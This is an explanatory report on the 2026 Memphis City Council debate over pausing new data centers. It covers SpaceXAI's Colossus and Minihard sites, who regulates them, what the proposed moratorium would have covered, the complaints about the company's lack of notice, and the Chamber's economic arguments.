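# The 2026 debate over pausing new data centers in Memphis

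## SpaceXAI's data centers in Memphis and who regulates them

A data center is a building full of computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Since 2024, Memphis, Tennessee, has had some of the largest in the world. They belong to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, which uses them for its chatbot, Grok, and rents capacity to Anthropic, another AI company. SpaceXAI was called xAI until 2026, when Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it (Scientific American, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). Musk has said he will rename it again, to SpaceXSI (DCD, *Elon Musk confirms TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC*).

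On August 18, 2026, the Memphis City Council took the first of three votes on a one-year moratorium, which would stop approvals of new data centers while the city wrote rules for them. The council rejected the one-year moratorium on October 20 and chose a shorter pause, as CBS News reported in *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* (2026).

Memphis took up the idea of pausing new data centers fairly late. By July 28, 2026, at least 15 states had considered pauses and at least 100 localities had approved them, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). In Tennessee, Warren, Knox and Coffee counties and the joint government of Nashville and Davidson County had paused data center permissions by mid-August, Memphis Flyer reported.

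### The four sites

In August 2026 SpaceXAI had four data center sites in the area, three in Memphis and one just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where Memphis ordinances don't apply. Most of the addresses and sizes below come from *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview. The details of the fourth building come from permit filings described in Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI plans $659M expansion at Memphis supercomputer site*.

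| Site | Address | District | Building | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road | South Memphis | Former Electrolux factory, 785,000 sq ft | August–September 2024 |
| Colossus 2, or "Macrohard" | 5420 Tulane Road | Whitehaven, Memphis | Warehouse from 2023, about 1 million sq ft | October 2025 (estimate) |
| Macrohardrr | 2400 Stateline Road | Southaven, Mississippi | Former logistics warehouse, about 810,000 sq ft | By August 2026 |
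| Minihard | 5414 Tulane Road | Whitehaven, Memphis | New four-story building, about 312,000 sq ft | Under construction in August 2026 |

The company has not always announced when its data centers opened. Epoch AI, a research group, reconstructs the dates from satellite images, company disclosures and the amount of cooling equipment on each site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the first construction work at Colossus 1 to April 24, 2024, and the first computing to August 11, less than four months later. By July 2025 the computers inside had about 340 megawatts of power.

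Sources disagree about when Colossus 2 came online. Teslarati says January 2026, while Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) says the first group of chips was operating by October 19, 2025. The earlier date is better supported, because the cooling installed by then matches the size of the first cluster described in SpaceX's stock-market filing, and Musk's posts fit the timing. By June 2026, the estimate for Colossus 2 had reached 946 megawatts, nearly three times the figure for Colossus 1. That estimate probably includes Macrohardrr, since Epoch AI lists several buildings under the name Colossus 2.

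On December 30, 2025, Musk announced the purchase of a third building, Macrohardrr. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) placed it in Southaven, next to Colossus 2. Converge Digest reported that operations were planned to start in February 2026. It is unclear whether the company met that date, but Memphis Flyer counted three data centers operating in the area in August, so Macrohardrr was very likely running by then.

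### How the first one came to Memphis

xAI was looking for a building it could fill quickly. Musk has said that the company heard it would need up to two years to build a data center from scratch, so it searched for a vacant factory instead. It reportedly considered eight locations around the country, according to Scientific American.

The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, pitched the city to Musk. On March 10, 2024, its chief executive, Ted Townsend, left the SXSW conference in Austin to speak with Musk by video from a hotel conference room. He had rehearsed the pitch at least a dozen times. "You essentially have one shot," he told Surrett, in *Behind the Musk deal*. If the date from the satellite images is right, construction began about six weeks after the call.

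The building is a former Electrolux appliance plant in a South Memphis industrial park that already had power infrastructure nearby. It stands near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood that freedmen founded in 1863. According to Word In Black, the land was already zoned for industry, and the city had no real regulations for data centers. The company rented the plant at first. A SpaceX affiliate later bought it for $185 million, according to CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026).

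The Greater Memphis Chamber stayed involved after the first deal. In March 2025 it announced that xAI had bought the Tulane Road property, and Townsend said in the announcement that the expansion reinforced the city's position as "a premier destination for technological innovation." WREG, a local television station, found from property records that an affiliated company had paid almost $80 million for the property. The Daily Memphian's *Colossus* describes contractors felling pines around the empty warehouse in late February, before the public knew what it was for.

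The Chamber recruits companies, but it issues no permits and its support does not bind the city. In August 2026, it asked the council to vote against the pause.

### How Minihard became known

The Daily Memphian's *XAI files $659 million building permit* (2026), published on March 3, described the application for the fourth building. It would be about 75 feet high, on a 79-acre parcel beside Colossus 2, but the company had not disclosed what it would do there. The building was on the public record for months before anyone in the council chamber called it a data center.

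Musk supplied the answer in late July. A user of X, his social network, posted a photo of construction on the campus, and Musk replied that the building on the right was Minihard. He said it would hold 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the same number as Macrohardrr, in a denser arrangement. This account comes from ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026), a Russian article of August 3 that relays the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. (Both names are jokes about Microsoft.)

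The reply came no later than July 30, when *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center* (Hardiman, 2026) reported that Musk appeared to have acknowledged the building. *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk's xAI calls 'home'* (Wittenberg, 2026), written on August 19, dated the announcement to two weeks earlier, which is slightly too recent. Council member JB Smiley Jr., a sponsor of the pause, said he had learned of the project through social media. There was also a dispute over whether the company or city officials should have told the council sooner.

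Satellite evidence indicates that Minihard was under construction in August 2026, though press accounts from those weeks disagreed. Hardiman's headline said it was already built, Wittenberg wrote that the company was "already building" it, and Word In Black wrote of "surprise plans." On June 15, 2026, the roof of what Epoch AI calls Building 3 was half complete, and in its August 12 update the group expected completion around February 25, 2027. Epoch AI does not use the name Minihard, but SpaceXAI's other buildings on that campus were existing warehouses, so the new roof almost certainly belongs to the new four-story structure.

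Minihard may have started operating sooner than the satellite estimate implied. Hardiman's *SpaceXAI could have a lot more data centers this time next year* counts four data centers operating in the region, and the industry directory Baxtel lists Minihard as operational on its *xAI* page, which includes news from November 2026. SpaceX also reported 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity as of September 30, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). That is roughly 400 megawatts more than the June estimates for the two Colossus sites combined, and about what 220,000 more chips would need. The match is only suggestive, because the company and the researchers may not be measuring quite the same thing.

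Three SpaceXAI sites were operating in August and a fourth was unfinished, so counts of three and four can both be correct. Hardiman reaches three differently in *SpaceXAI planning data center on land bought from Southaven*, by counting only the known data centers on the campus along the state line. That count excludes Colossus 1, which is nearly eight miles from Minihard. On November 3, 2026, Baxtel reported two more sites in Southaven, Gun Range and Spam.

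### Which public body decides what

No single agency approves a data center in Memphis. A company that wants to build applies to the Memphis and Shelby County Division of Planning and Development, which the city and county run jointly. xAI filed its Tulane Road application there. The Unified Development Code, also joint, determines which land uses are allowed where. If the code already allows a use on a piece of land, the owner may build it by right, without a council vote. Hardiman points out in *Memphis City Council to consider data center moratorium* that all of xAI's existing local data centers are in industrial districts.

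The City Council can change those rules for the city, or suspend approvals while it works on new ones. The August ordinance would have stopped building permits and site plans for new data centers, according to Hardiman, in *Council committee passes data center pause*. The council also makes other decisions that involve the company. It votes on sales of city land and decides how to spend the share of data center taxes that the Community Benefits Ordinance sets aside for nearby neighborhoods.

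Dries (2026) reported on August 31, in *City Council talks data center pause and votes on new MATA board*, that the lasting rules were to go into the development code. The city and county share the code, so amending it requires the agreement of both the council and the Shelby County Commission, the county's elected legislature.

Mayor Paul Young runs the city administration and deals directly with the company's executives, but he has limited formal leverage over them. According to Fortune (2025), he said in June 2025 that no tax incentives or public dollars were tied to the project. The city therefore had no incentive contract in which to set conditions. The city attorney acknowledged that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership" to get the company to finish the water recycling plant it had promised, according to Scientific American.

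Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), which the city owns, supplies the data centers with electricity and water. It handles requests to connect to the grid and studies how much power it can deliver. In May 2025 it was supplying Colossus 1 with 150 megawatts, and xAI had asked for 150 more. It was also studying options for supplying Tulane Road with between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts, although xAI had not made a final request. MLGW gets its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal producer that Congress created in 1933. Memphis is TVA's largest customer, but the city council has no authority over TVA.

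Both utilities matter less at Colossus 2 than at the first site. Cleanview found that, as of May 2026, Colossus 2 had no utility power and ran on gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. The turbines send electricity across the state line to Memphis, but they release their exhaust in Mississippi, which also issued their permit.

In Tennessee, the Shelby County Health Department issues air permits for such turbines. It issued one for 15 turbines at Colossus 1 on July 2, 2025, according to a letter to Musk from Pallone (2026), a Democratic congressman. In Mississippi, the state's Department of Environmental Quality issues the permits. According to Converge Digest, Mississippi also certified the project for tax exemptions on computing equipment, and Southaven and DeSoto County extended agreements under which the company pays a fee in place of ordinary taxes.

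Tennessee's legislature can override many of the data center rules Memphis might adopt. In August 2026, State Senator Heidi Campbell, a Nashville Democrat, said she would introduce a bill guaranteeing local governments the right to approve or reject data centers. The Memphis Flyer reported that her announcement came amid concern that the General Assembly would instead restrict local regulation.

### The three readings

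A Memphis ordinance becomes law only after a majority of the council has voted for it three times, in votes called readings. A committee usually looks at the proposal first, and the gaps between readings give members time to amend it and residents time to object.

On August 18, 2026, a council committee passed an ordinance to pause new data centers for one year, and all 13 council members voted for it on first reading that afternoon, according to Word In Black. The second reading was on the agenda for September 1. By then opposition had begun to form. Two members had proposed regulatory frameworks for data centers as a middle ground, and others tried to delay those proposals through procedure, The Daily Memphian (2026) reported. In October the council postponed its decision for a second time while more than 100 residents protested, according to Baxtel. The council voted on October 20, and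 the ordinance did not pass.

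## What the one-year pause would and would not have stopped

The August ordinance would have stopped Memphis from approving new data centers for a year. It would not have affected those already running, and it probably would not have stopped Minihard, the building that prompted it. Its effect on other projects depends on its definition of a data center, which was very broad in some ways and had gaps in others.

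### The sponsors

The first published list of the bill's sponsors differs from the later ones. On August 17, the day before the first vote, Memphis Flyer named council chair Jana Swearengen-Washington, Yolanda Cooper-Sutton and former chair JB Smiley Jr. Its report on the next day's committee meeting listed Jerri Green, then the Democratic candidate for governor, instead of Cooper-Sutton. Word In Black's *Memphis wants to hit pause on Musk's data center boom* (2026) also credits the bill to Smiley, Swearengen-Washington and Green, so the later list is safer to use. Memphis Flyer did not explain the difference, which may reflect a correction or a late change of sponsor.

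Cooper-Sutton had opposed the company since it arrived in 2024. At a committee meeting in 2025, she told Brent Mayo, one of its representatives, that his boss "does not do good business," and Smiley cut off her microphone for getting personal. She cast the only vote that day against selling land to the company for a wastewater treatment plant. Since all 13 members voted for the pause on first reading, her absence from the later list does not suggest she had changed her mind. Smiley had not voted against the land sale, which gives some support to the sponsors' claim that their ordinance was not "anti-business."

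### What the city would have stopped doing

The ordinance would have paused the "acceptance, processing, approval, and issuance" of permits for zoning, land use, construction and related infrastructure, according to its formal title, which the technology blog 512 Pixels quotes in *Memphis Moves Forward on Proposed 12-Month Data Center Moratorium*. City staff could not have accepted new applications, and they would have had to stop work on those they already had, including approving and issuing permits.

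A Nashville bill from June 2026 has almost the same title as the Memphis measure, but it lists grading permits instead of land use and infrastructure permits (The Pamphleteer, *BL2026-1438*, 2026). The Memphis drafters probably borrowed Nashville's wording, unless both cities used a common model.

The pause would have stopped building permits and site plans, as Hardiman reported from a copy of the ordinance. A site plan shows planners where the buildings, driveways and utilities on a property will go, and a building permit allows the construction itself. Stopping both was sensible because SpaceXAI builds by right on industrial land, so a pause on rezoning alone would not have affected it. *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall* (Hardiman, 2026) described the same scope on September 1.

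The ordinance needed three readings, and the first two were two weeks apart on the council's calendar, so a developer would have had about a month to file for a permit before the pause could become law. Judging by the ordinance's title, the city would also have stopped processing and issuing permits, so the developer would have needed to receive the permit before the pause began.

Savannah, Georgia, addressed early filers more explicitly in a similar measure, listed on its council's August 27, 2026, agenda as *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium*. The draft would hold pending applications until the pause ended and preserve their filing dates, so applicants would be delayed but keep their place in line.

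As of August, the proposed Memphis pause was to last one year, until about September 2027 if the council passed it at the first opportunity. Memphis Flyer reported that the environmental group Protect Our Aquifer welcomed it as "12 months to write the rules" that Memphis should have had for more than two years. The version that failed on October 20 would have lasted 18 months, according to Gainor and Reiss (2026) in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*. The council passed a 135-day halt instead, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*.

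Dries reported that the city was to spend the year writing rules into the Unified Development Code. Swearengen-Washington said the city owed residents a full review of noise, environmental impact and strain on infrastructure. Smiley pointed out that Memphis had no rules on how close a data center could be to schools and neighborhoods or how much noise it could make. A land-use code can address most of these concerns.

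Swearengen-Washington also called for community benefit arrangements, training programs and hiring commitments, which fit less well in a land-use code. Cities more often get hiring commitments by negotiating with a company than by zoning its land. So even if the code amendments had been finished, they might not have achieved everything the sponsors wanted from the pause.

The ordinance would not have applied to existing data centers, as Hardiman had expected before the vote. SpaceXAI's centers would have stayed because they were already running and did not need the approvals that the city was going to withhold. Their industrial zoning would not have exempted them, because the ordinance's definition of a data center makes no exception for industrial land.

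### What counted as a data center

The ordinance defined a data center as any "building, structure, campus, or facility" primarily designed to house, operate or maintain servers, data storage, networking equipment, telecommunications infrastructure or other electronics that handle digital information. The definition also covered supporting equipment, including cooling systems, backup generators, substations and batteries. It set no minimum for floor area, electricity use or water use.

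Savannah's pause, by contrast, would apply mainly to data centers designed to draw 10 megawatts or more. Colossus 1 alone had about 340 megawatts by July 2025. With Savannah's threshold, Memphis could still have covered buildings on SpaceXAI's scale while exempting nearly everyone else.

A size threshold makes an ordinance more complicated, because a developer can split one large project into several small ones to stay under it. Much of Savannah's draft is meant to prevent this. It adds together the electrical capacity of data centers that are within 1,000 feet of one another, share equipment such as a substation, or have a common owner. Two companies count as having a common owner if one holds at least 25 percent of the other. The draft also forbids developers from dividing or phasing a project to avoid the limit, and it lets the city manager decide when several projects count as one. Memphis's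 definition had no size limit, so it didn't need these rules.

A numeric threshold can still leave doubts about scope. Baltimore's bill also set its threshold at 10 megawatts, and some officials there still worried that it would cover unrelated projects, according to WCBM's *Baltimore City Council considers data center moratorium*. Knoxville's council agreed on July 7 to a looser one-year pause on "large" data centers, although the city's codes did not yet define data centers, according to City of Knoxville's *City Council Approves North Waterfront Plan, Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

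The word "designed" in the Memphis definition is another problem. SpaceXAI's three running data centers occupy a converted factory and two converted warehouses, none of which was "primarily designed" for servers in the literal sense. A planner or judge would probably have said that refitting a warehouse amounts to redesigning it, but a company trying to avoid the pause could have argued otherwise.

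Savannah's draft leaves much less room for that argument. It defines a data center by its primary purpose. It also separately bars converting any warehouse or large industrial building of 200,000 square feet or more into a data center, whether or not the building is vacant and however little power the data center would use. The smallest of the three buildings that SpaceXAI had converted around Memphis was nearly four times that size.

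### Whether it was a pause or a ban

In August, Swearengen-Washington said, "So this moratorium is not a ban, but it's a pause." She argued that it did not reject economic development but gave the city "time and a voice." This is a fair description of the ordinance, because the pause had an end date and closed nothing. It also fits the usual meaning of "moratorium," which the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as a temporary pause on new approvals that does not halt projects the city has already approved.

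Protect Our Aquifer also conceded that the ordinance would not "close or reverse" existing facilities, and said that a pause "is not a verdict on this industry." This limit mattered because some of the group's requests concerned sites already running. For instance, it asked SpaceXAI for a detailed schedule and a completion date for the promised water recycling plant. A stop on new permits would have given the city no new power to demand either.

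Word In Black also reports that Swearengen-Washington stressed that the legislation did not block any new projects. That claim is overstated, because for one year the legislation would have blocked every new data center in the city that still needed a permit.

A company that had Colossus 1 running within four months might well have taken a project elsewhere rather than wait a year. The pause would then have had much the same effect on that project as a refusal.

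The pause might also have lasted longer than a year. The proposal grew from 12 months to 18 before the council's October vote, and a city that has not finished its rules on time has an obvious reason to extend a pause. Savannah's draft limits this risk by setting a 155-day pause and allowing one extension of up to 60 days if the required study is unfinished. The total cannot exceed 215 days unless a court suspends the pause. Swearengen-Washington's description was accurate in August, but it would have stayed accurate only if the council had finished the rules and let the pause end.

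### Five cases

Minihard is the most important test because it prompted the ordinance. Smiley said on August 18 that he had decided to propose the pause after learning of the building, Wittenberg reported. The roof had already been half complete in mid-June. A city has normally issued the main permit by that stage of construction, and a pause on new permits does not cancel one that a builder already holds.

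Minihard's head start would have protected it from the pause. Owning the land would not have exempted SpaceXAI, since owners need building permits too.

The ordinance could still have affected Minihard if the building needed more permits. The title covered "other associated infrastructure permits," and the definition included substations and cooling systems. Large buildings often need further approvals during construction, such as for electrical work. If Minihard had still lacked one when the pause took effect, the city could have withheld it under a strict reading of the ordinance, leaving the building unfinished. SpaceXAI would almost certainly have fought this by claiming a vested right, a legal protection for some projects against rules adopted after they are approved or begun.

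Swearengen-Washington said the pause would let the city analyze the fourth center's environmental impact. The city could have done that, but the pause most likely would not have stopped the center's construction.

It is less clear whether the pause would have stopped another building on one of SpaceXAI's Memphis campuses. On August 17, Memphis Flyer wrote that it was not yet known how the ordinance would affect the company's expansion. The ordinance's definition of a data center does not fully settle the question because it covers both a "building" and a "campus." If each building is a data center, another one beside Minihard would be new and the city could not approve it. If the whole campus is the data center, SpaceXAI could say it was only enlarging an existing one.

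The first reading is better because a new building needs its own building permit and usually its own site plan, both of which the ordinance would have blocked. Council members also described the pause as a way to regulate expansions on the city's own terms. Other cities' wording is more explicit. A draft from Oklahoma City covers permits for "the expansion of" property for data centers, and Savannah's covers the enlargement of an existing facility to 10 megawatts or more.

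The pause would not have stopped SpaceXAI from adding or replacing chips inside existing buildings at Colossus 2, unless the work needed a permit that the city treated as belonging to a new data center. This is a large gap, because more chips can require much more electricity and cooling without changing the outside of a building. Savannah's draft comes closer to covering this kind of growth because it measures electrical capacity. Under that draft, a data center already operating in a converted warehouse loses its exemption if it seeks more floor area or power.

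Whether the pause would have stopped an ordinary company's project depends on where the company planned to put its servers. A hospital could still have added a server room to a new clinic, because a clinic is not designed primarily to house computers. If the hospital had put the servers in a small separate building, that building would have met the definition, and the city could not have permitted it for a year. The reference to telecommunications infrastructure could also have covered a telephone company's equipment building. Savannah's draft exempts data centers below 10 megawatts unless they are in large converted buildings. It also exempts telecommunications facilities that Georgia regulates under a separate law.

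Memphis would probably have gained little from delaying small facilities such as a hospital's server building, since none of the sponsors' stated concerns was about them. City planners might have found a way to let small projects through, but the definition of a data center gave them little basis for doing so. The sponsors would have given up almost nothing by exempting small facilities.

The pause would not have stopped construction in Southaven, because a Memphis ordinance has no force in Mississippi. On September 1, the day the Memphis council was due to take its second vote, Southaven's mayor and aldermen approved the design of another SpaceXAI building. It is a data storage facility of roughly 660,000 square feet at 8425 Tulane Road, across from the company's Southaven power plant (Strebig, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*). The city had owned the 51-acre property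 and used it for police and fire training, so it is probably the site that the directory Baxtel lists as Gun Range. In exchange, an affiliate of SpaceXAI gave Southaven 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new city facilities.

The Memphis proposal probably did not cause that deal, since a land swap of this size usually takes longer than two weeks to arrange. But the deal shows how easily the company could keep expanding during a pause in Memphis, on land a few miles down the same road and next to its own power supply. Charlie Hoots, the only alderman to vote against the design, told Strebig that too much was going on and nothing was finished. "Wish we had an ordinance on data centers," he said.

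## Whether residents and the council should have been told

JB Smiley Jr. proposed the pause partly because he had found out about Minihard, SpaceXAI's fourth data center, through social media. In August 2026, he and other supporters argued roughly that a project that will affect a neighborhood for years should not go ahead until residents and their elected officials know about it and have had a chance to respond. They said nobody had given residents and officials that chance with Minihard, so Memphis should stop approving data centers until it has a rule that requires notice. No one person made the whole argument, and the people who made parts of it did not all have the same complaint.

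### The complaints about secrecy

Smiley was speaking mainly for the council. Wittenberg reported that he said on August 18 that neither its members nor residents knew about the building. According to the Memphis Flyer, he told his colleagues that they "can't say we represent people if we're not doing our job."

Justin J. Pearson, the Democratic state representative for Boxtown and then a candidate for Congress, said the company had built the center "right under our noses, without the knowledge or input of the communities" that would bear the consequences. "That is not how responsible development should happen," he said in the statement, which Memphis Flyer published on August 17.

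In an opinion article for the Memphis *Commercial Appeal*, which Word In Black quotes, Pearson estimated that the company's four data centers would together need 2 gigawatts of power, enough for a million homes. Even a fraction of that is far more than an ordinary warehouse or factory uses, so it is reasonable to treat the neighbors as having a stake.

For nearly five months, nobody told the council or the neighbors what was going up, and Musk did not name the building until late July. The claim that nobody knew still needs some qualification. The permit application had been public since early March, so anyone following the company could have guessed what the building was for, and a council member could have asked.

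SpaceXAI had also received a written request for this kind of notice. On February 25, Cohen (2026), a Memphis congressman, wrote to Brent Mayo, the company's vice president of operations, asking the company to commit to "advance notice with opportunities for meaningful public engagement" on any additional facilities or power plants. He wrote that key details about its existing facilities seemed to have come out too late for residents to have much influence. The Daily Memphian's report on the permit application appeared six days later. Cohen had no power to make the company agree, but after his letter it almost certainly knew that some people wanted advance notice.

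### The petition and the testimony

The online petition *Pass Memphis's Data Center Moratorium Now* went up on August 17 and drew at least 233 signatures. It comes closest to stating the whole argument, urging the council to act "before another project moves forward without the community even knowing." But it is weak evidence of what residents knew. It quotes Pearson's statement and lists the same sponsors and counties as that day's Memphis Flyer story, so its writer probably relied on that story. It also says the fourth data center had opened, when the building was still under construction.

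The petition also objects to waiting "for a company to build first and make repairs after." The council was about to decide how to spend $3.3 million in data center taxes on neighborhoods near Colossus 1. Money for repairs can make up for some of the harm, but it arrives too late for residents to influence the project.

Word In Black's *Memphis May Pause Its AI Boom Then Start It Right Back Up* (2026) lists secrecy alongside pollution and noise among residents' grievances, and several people who spoke or wrote in favor of the pause said little about secrecy. Richard Massey, a community organizer and University of Memphis student, wrote in *Other cities have limited data center development. Memphis can too* (August 24, 2026) that Memphians had been offered a "false choice" between data centers without safeguards and being left behind. Charity Scott's *The Memphis data center moratorium is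 about putting people first, not corporations* (October 5, 2026) begins with a hospital visit to a young cousin.

Johnathan Isom, a cofounder of the community service group Young Minds United, told the council the city needed time to study the risks and set up protections. He wanted to be sure communities were not left behind "like we've been left behind for so long," according to West Kentucky Star, which covered the October vote. Notice would help with that, but it would not provide the study time or protections he asked for.

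On September 1, Philip Spinosa, a council member, presented a framework of data center rules that would not stop construction. Amber Sherman, a community organizer, said residents had asked for a "very clear data center moratorium," not his framework. According to the Memphis Flyer, she asked why council members, "especially the white ones," so often disregard the community, and said the council was trying to appease businesses and donors. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, a council member who supported the pause, said the council had told her she could not go forward with a framework she was preparing with Erika Sugarmon, a county commissioner.

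Spinosa called his framework "a first step" and said he wanted community members to help work out the solutions. The council had not yet turned the residents down, since the pause passed its second reading the same day. Sherman's complaint looks stronger after October, when the council rejected the long pause in front of a large crowd that had come to support it. But a rule requiring companies to announce their plans would not have helped her, because she already knew about the data centers and wanted the council to do what residents asked.

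### Whether the company owed anyone notice

SpaceXAI probably had no legal duty to tell the council about Minihard, because it was building by right on its own land. Council member Rhonda Logan said of the first site in October, "He saw the land, he bought the land, he built this facility."

Logan was explaining the limits of the council's power, not defending Musk. Nobody seems to have publicly defended the silence about Minihard on these grounds. The Greater Memphis Chamber had used a similar defense for Colossus 1, saying that a private business had no obligation to seek community feedback, according to a 2025 investigation by ProPublica and MLK50, a Memphis newsroom. The investigation also found that no elected body had to review the project because the company had not sought tax incentives, and that some officials learned of it from the news. In August 2026 the Chamber argued against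 the pause on different grounds, mainly that it would make Memphis less competitive.

Smiley and Pearson argued that the council and the neighborhoods deserved better treatment than the law required. The Chamber's old defense would be a good answer to a charge that the company broke a notice law, but it doesn't address their argument. If the company followed the rules and still surprised everyone, that is a reason to change the rules. Bobby White, the Chamber's chief government affairs officer, came close to agreeing in 2025, when he said he had advised activists that changing a company's behavior "comes down to changing the policy that allows for it."

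A better argument for the company is that by-right zoning is meant to have the public argue about a piece of land once, when the city zones it, so that owners can then rely on the result. Owners lose much of that certainty if they have to justify each permitted building to the neighbors. This principle is sensible for a warehouse but much less persuasive for a data center that uses hundreds of megawatts, because Memphis had no real rules for data centers when the first one arrived, and probably no one had such a use in mind when the city zoned the land.

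Kelly Lomax (2026), an executive at the logistics company Dunavant, wrote on August 24 in *We can have data centers while also protecting Memphis and Memphians* that some neighbors "feel unheard" and called this "a gap we have to close." But Lomax argued that a blanket moratorium would fix none of the problems and would not remove the plants already running.

Lomax is right that a pause does not inform anyone. The council could write a notice rule while still issuing permits, and a pause would only prevent other projects from getting permits before the rule was ready. That risk was real, since SpaceXAI had gone from one local site to four in about two years. But a notice rule can be short and should not take a year to write. A year-long pause makes more sense for the harder rules that supporters wanted on water, noise and location.

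### What residents had heard about the first site

KeShaun Pearson, Justin Pearson's brother, runs the group Memphis Community Against Pollution. He said in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Promise of "The Peace of Plenty"* that before the first data center opened, everything residents had heard from MLGW, the city utility, led them to expect it would draw its power from the city's grid. The company brought in dozens of gas turbines instead.

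In mid-June 2025, when the turbines were the main local controversy, the Chamber mailed a postcard to residents of at least two neighborhoods. It said the company was operating "in full compliance" with all applicable regulations and oversight. It also carried the logos of nine public agencies that the Chamber said had "regulatory oversight and authority" over the data center.

ProPublica and MLK50 checked the list with the agencies. Only two of the nine, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Shelby County Health Department, had clear authority over residents' main worries, air quality and health. Five others oversaw things like fire safety, zoning and whistleblower complaints. MLGW and the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation said they had no authority over the facility, although the state agency had issued a permit related to construction and stormwater. MLGW's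 spokesperson said the postcard was "in error."

White, who wrote the text, said he had used "regulatory" loosely. He had wanted to show residents that the company had consulted others when it set up in Memphis, and he said the company had not asked for the postcard. He also accused activists of misleading people about whether the turbines broke existing rules. In a webinar the next month, the Chamber changed its wording to say that the agencies had provided oversight, input "and/or strategic alignment."

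Besides the postcard, the Chamber hosted at least 12 invitation-only meetings about the project, but no open public ones. Marilyn Gooch, whose family has lived in Boxtown for seven generations, heard White speak at a nearby church that spring. She had planned to ask questions but decided not to after he focused on the money. Gooch had handled workplace safety reports before retiring, and when she saw the postcard, she doubted that the agencies could monitor everything it implied.

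The company said very little. According to ProPublica and MLK50, the community's only chance to hear from it in person was an April 2025 health department hearing on the turbines, where Mayo read a statement and left before the public comments began. He also appeared before a council committee that year, when the company wanted to buy city land. Both times, the company needed something from a public body. For Minihard, it needed only permits from city staff, which may be why no one from the company came to explain the building.

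The Chamber's postcard is good evidence against relying on voluntary notice, because residents got much of their information from the Chamber while it was promoting the project, and some of that information was wrong. But the postcard concerned a different site a year earlier, and none of this is evidence that anyone deliberately concealed Minihard.

### Public notice

The environmental group Protect Our Aquifer asked the council on August 18 to adopt minimum standards for data centers, including one for public notice. Council member Jeff Warren included public disclosure in his own framework in September.

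If the notice rule went into the Unified Development Code, the council and the Shelby County Commission would both have to approve it. Sarah Houston, the group's executive director, asked for a joint city and county ordinance on September 1. The council could probably take a smaller step by itself, such as asking the planning office to alert members whenever it receives a data center application.

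Minihard's permit application was already public, so a rule that only made the city publish applications would have changed little. A useful rule would require applicants to say what a building is for and require that the neighbors be told. People in Memphis would then have known about Minihard by early March, well before the roof went on.

Even a strong notice rule would not give residents a say in whether a data center is built. As long as data centers remain a by-right use, the city must issue a permit if the plans meet the code, even if neighbors object. For objections to affect the decision, each project would need a hearing or a council vote, which would require changing where the code allows data centers by right.

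### Nondisclosure agreements

Houston also wanted Memphis to ban city officials from signing nondisclosure agreements, which require them to keep a company's plans secret. Companies use these agreements in data center deals around the country. *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Hawkins, 2026) reported on August 27 that several state and local officials in Louisiana had signed them with a technology company, to the surprise of residents. But neither Smiley nor Pearson alleged in their August statements that such an agreement had kept Minihard quiet.

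The council could probably impose this ban on city officials without the county, and the commission could do the same for county officials. The city's ban should name MLGW, since a company may discuss its electricity needs with the utility long before it applies for a building permit. The legislature would have to decide on any ban for state officials, and neither local body could bind the Tennessee Valley Authority or anyone in Mississippi.

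A bigger gap is that a ban on officials' confidentiality agreements would not cover the Chamber, which recruited Musk, because it is a private association. A company could still negotiate with the Chamber in secret and approach the city late.

Companies have ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as keeping a seller from raising the price of land. That reason did not apply to Minihard, because SpaceXAI already owned the property. A ban on secrecy that began when a company applied for its first permit would allow confidential early negotiations and still prevent this kind of surprise.

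### Seats for residents

On August 18, Protect Our Aquifer also asked the council to designate voting seats for residents directly affected by data centers, alongside experts from different industries. The council could most likely set up a city advisory board and appoint its members, but a joint board would need the county's agreement.

The value of a vote would depend on what the board could decide. An advisory board would be easy to create, but officials could ignore it. To let the board approve or refuse projects, the council and the commission would probably have to write that power into the development code. The board still could not decide on air permits for gas turbines, which the county health department issues. Appeals against those permits go to the Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board, whose members are also appointed.

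The council would have to decide who counts as directly affected. The board could use the five-mile radius that the Community Benefits Ordinance already uses to distribute tax money. Around the Tulane Road campus, though, that area includes part of Southaven, where people live close to the buildings but cannot vote in Memphis. Neighborhood associations might be better placed than the council to choose the resident members, because Sherman would have little reason to trust a board if the council filled it with people who already shared the council's views.

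## Jobs, tax revenue and competition for investment

A notice rule would have cost Memphis very little. Opponents of the pause said that in a year without new data center permits, the city would lose a lot of construction work, tax growth and appeal to companies looking for a site. Supporters rarely denied that data centers bring in money. Johnathan Isom, speaking for the pause before the October 2026 vote, acknowledged the promises of jobs and investment but told the council to consider the city's air, water and electricity too, West Kentucky Star reported. The two sides disagreed about how much the city would lose by waiting and whether waiting would get it better terms.

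### The Chamber's argument

The Greater Memphis Chamber asked the council on August 18, 2026, to vote no. Its statement, which Memphis Flyer quoted that day, amounts to this argument:

1. Memphis has the power, infrastructure, water and logistics that large data centers need.
2. Several other communities oppose data centers because they lack these things.
3. Each refusal elsewhere leaves companies with fewer places to build, so Memphis can bargain harder.
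4. A moratorium gives up that bargaining power just when it is greatest.

(The Chamber said Memphis "has all three," although its list has four items.)

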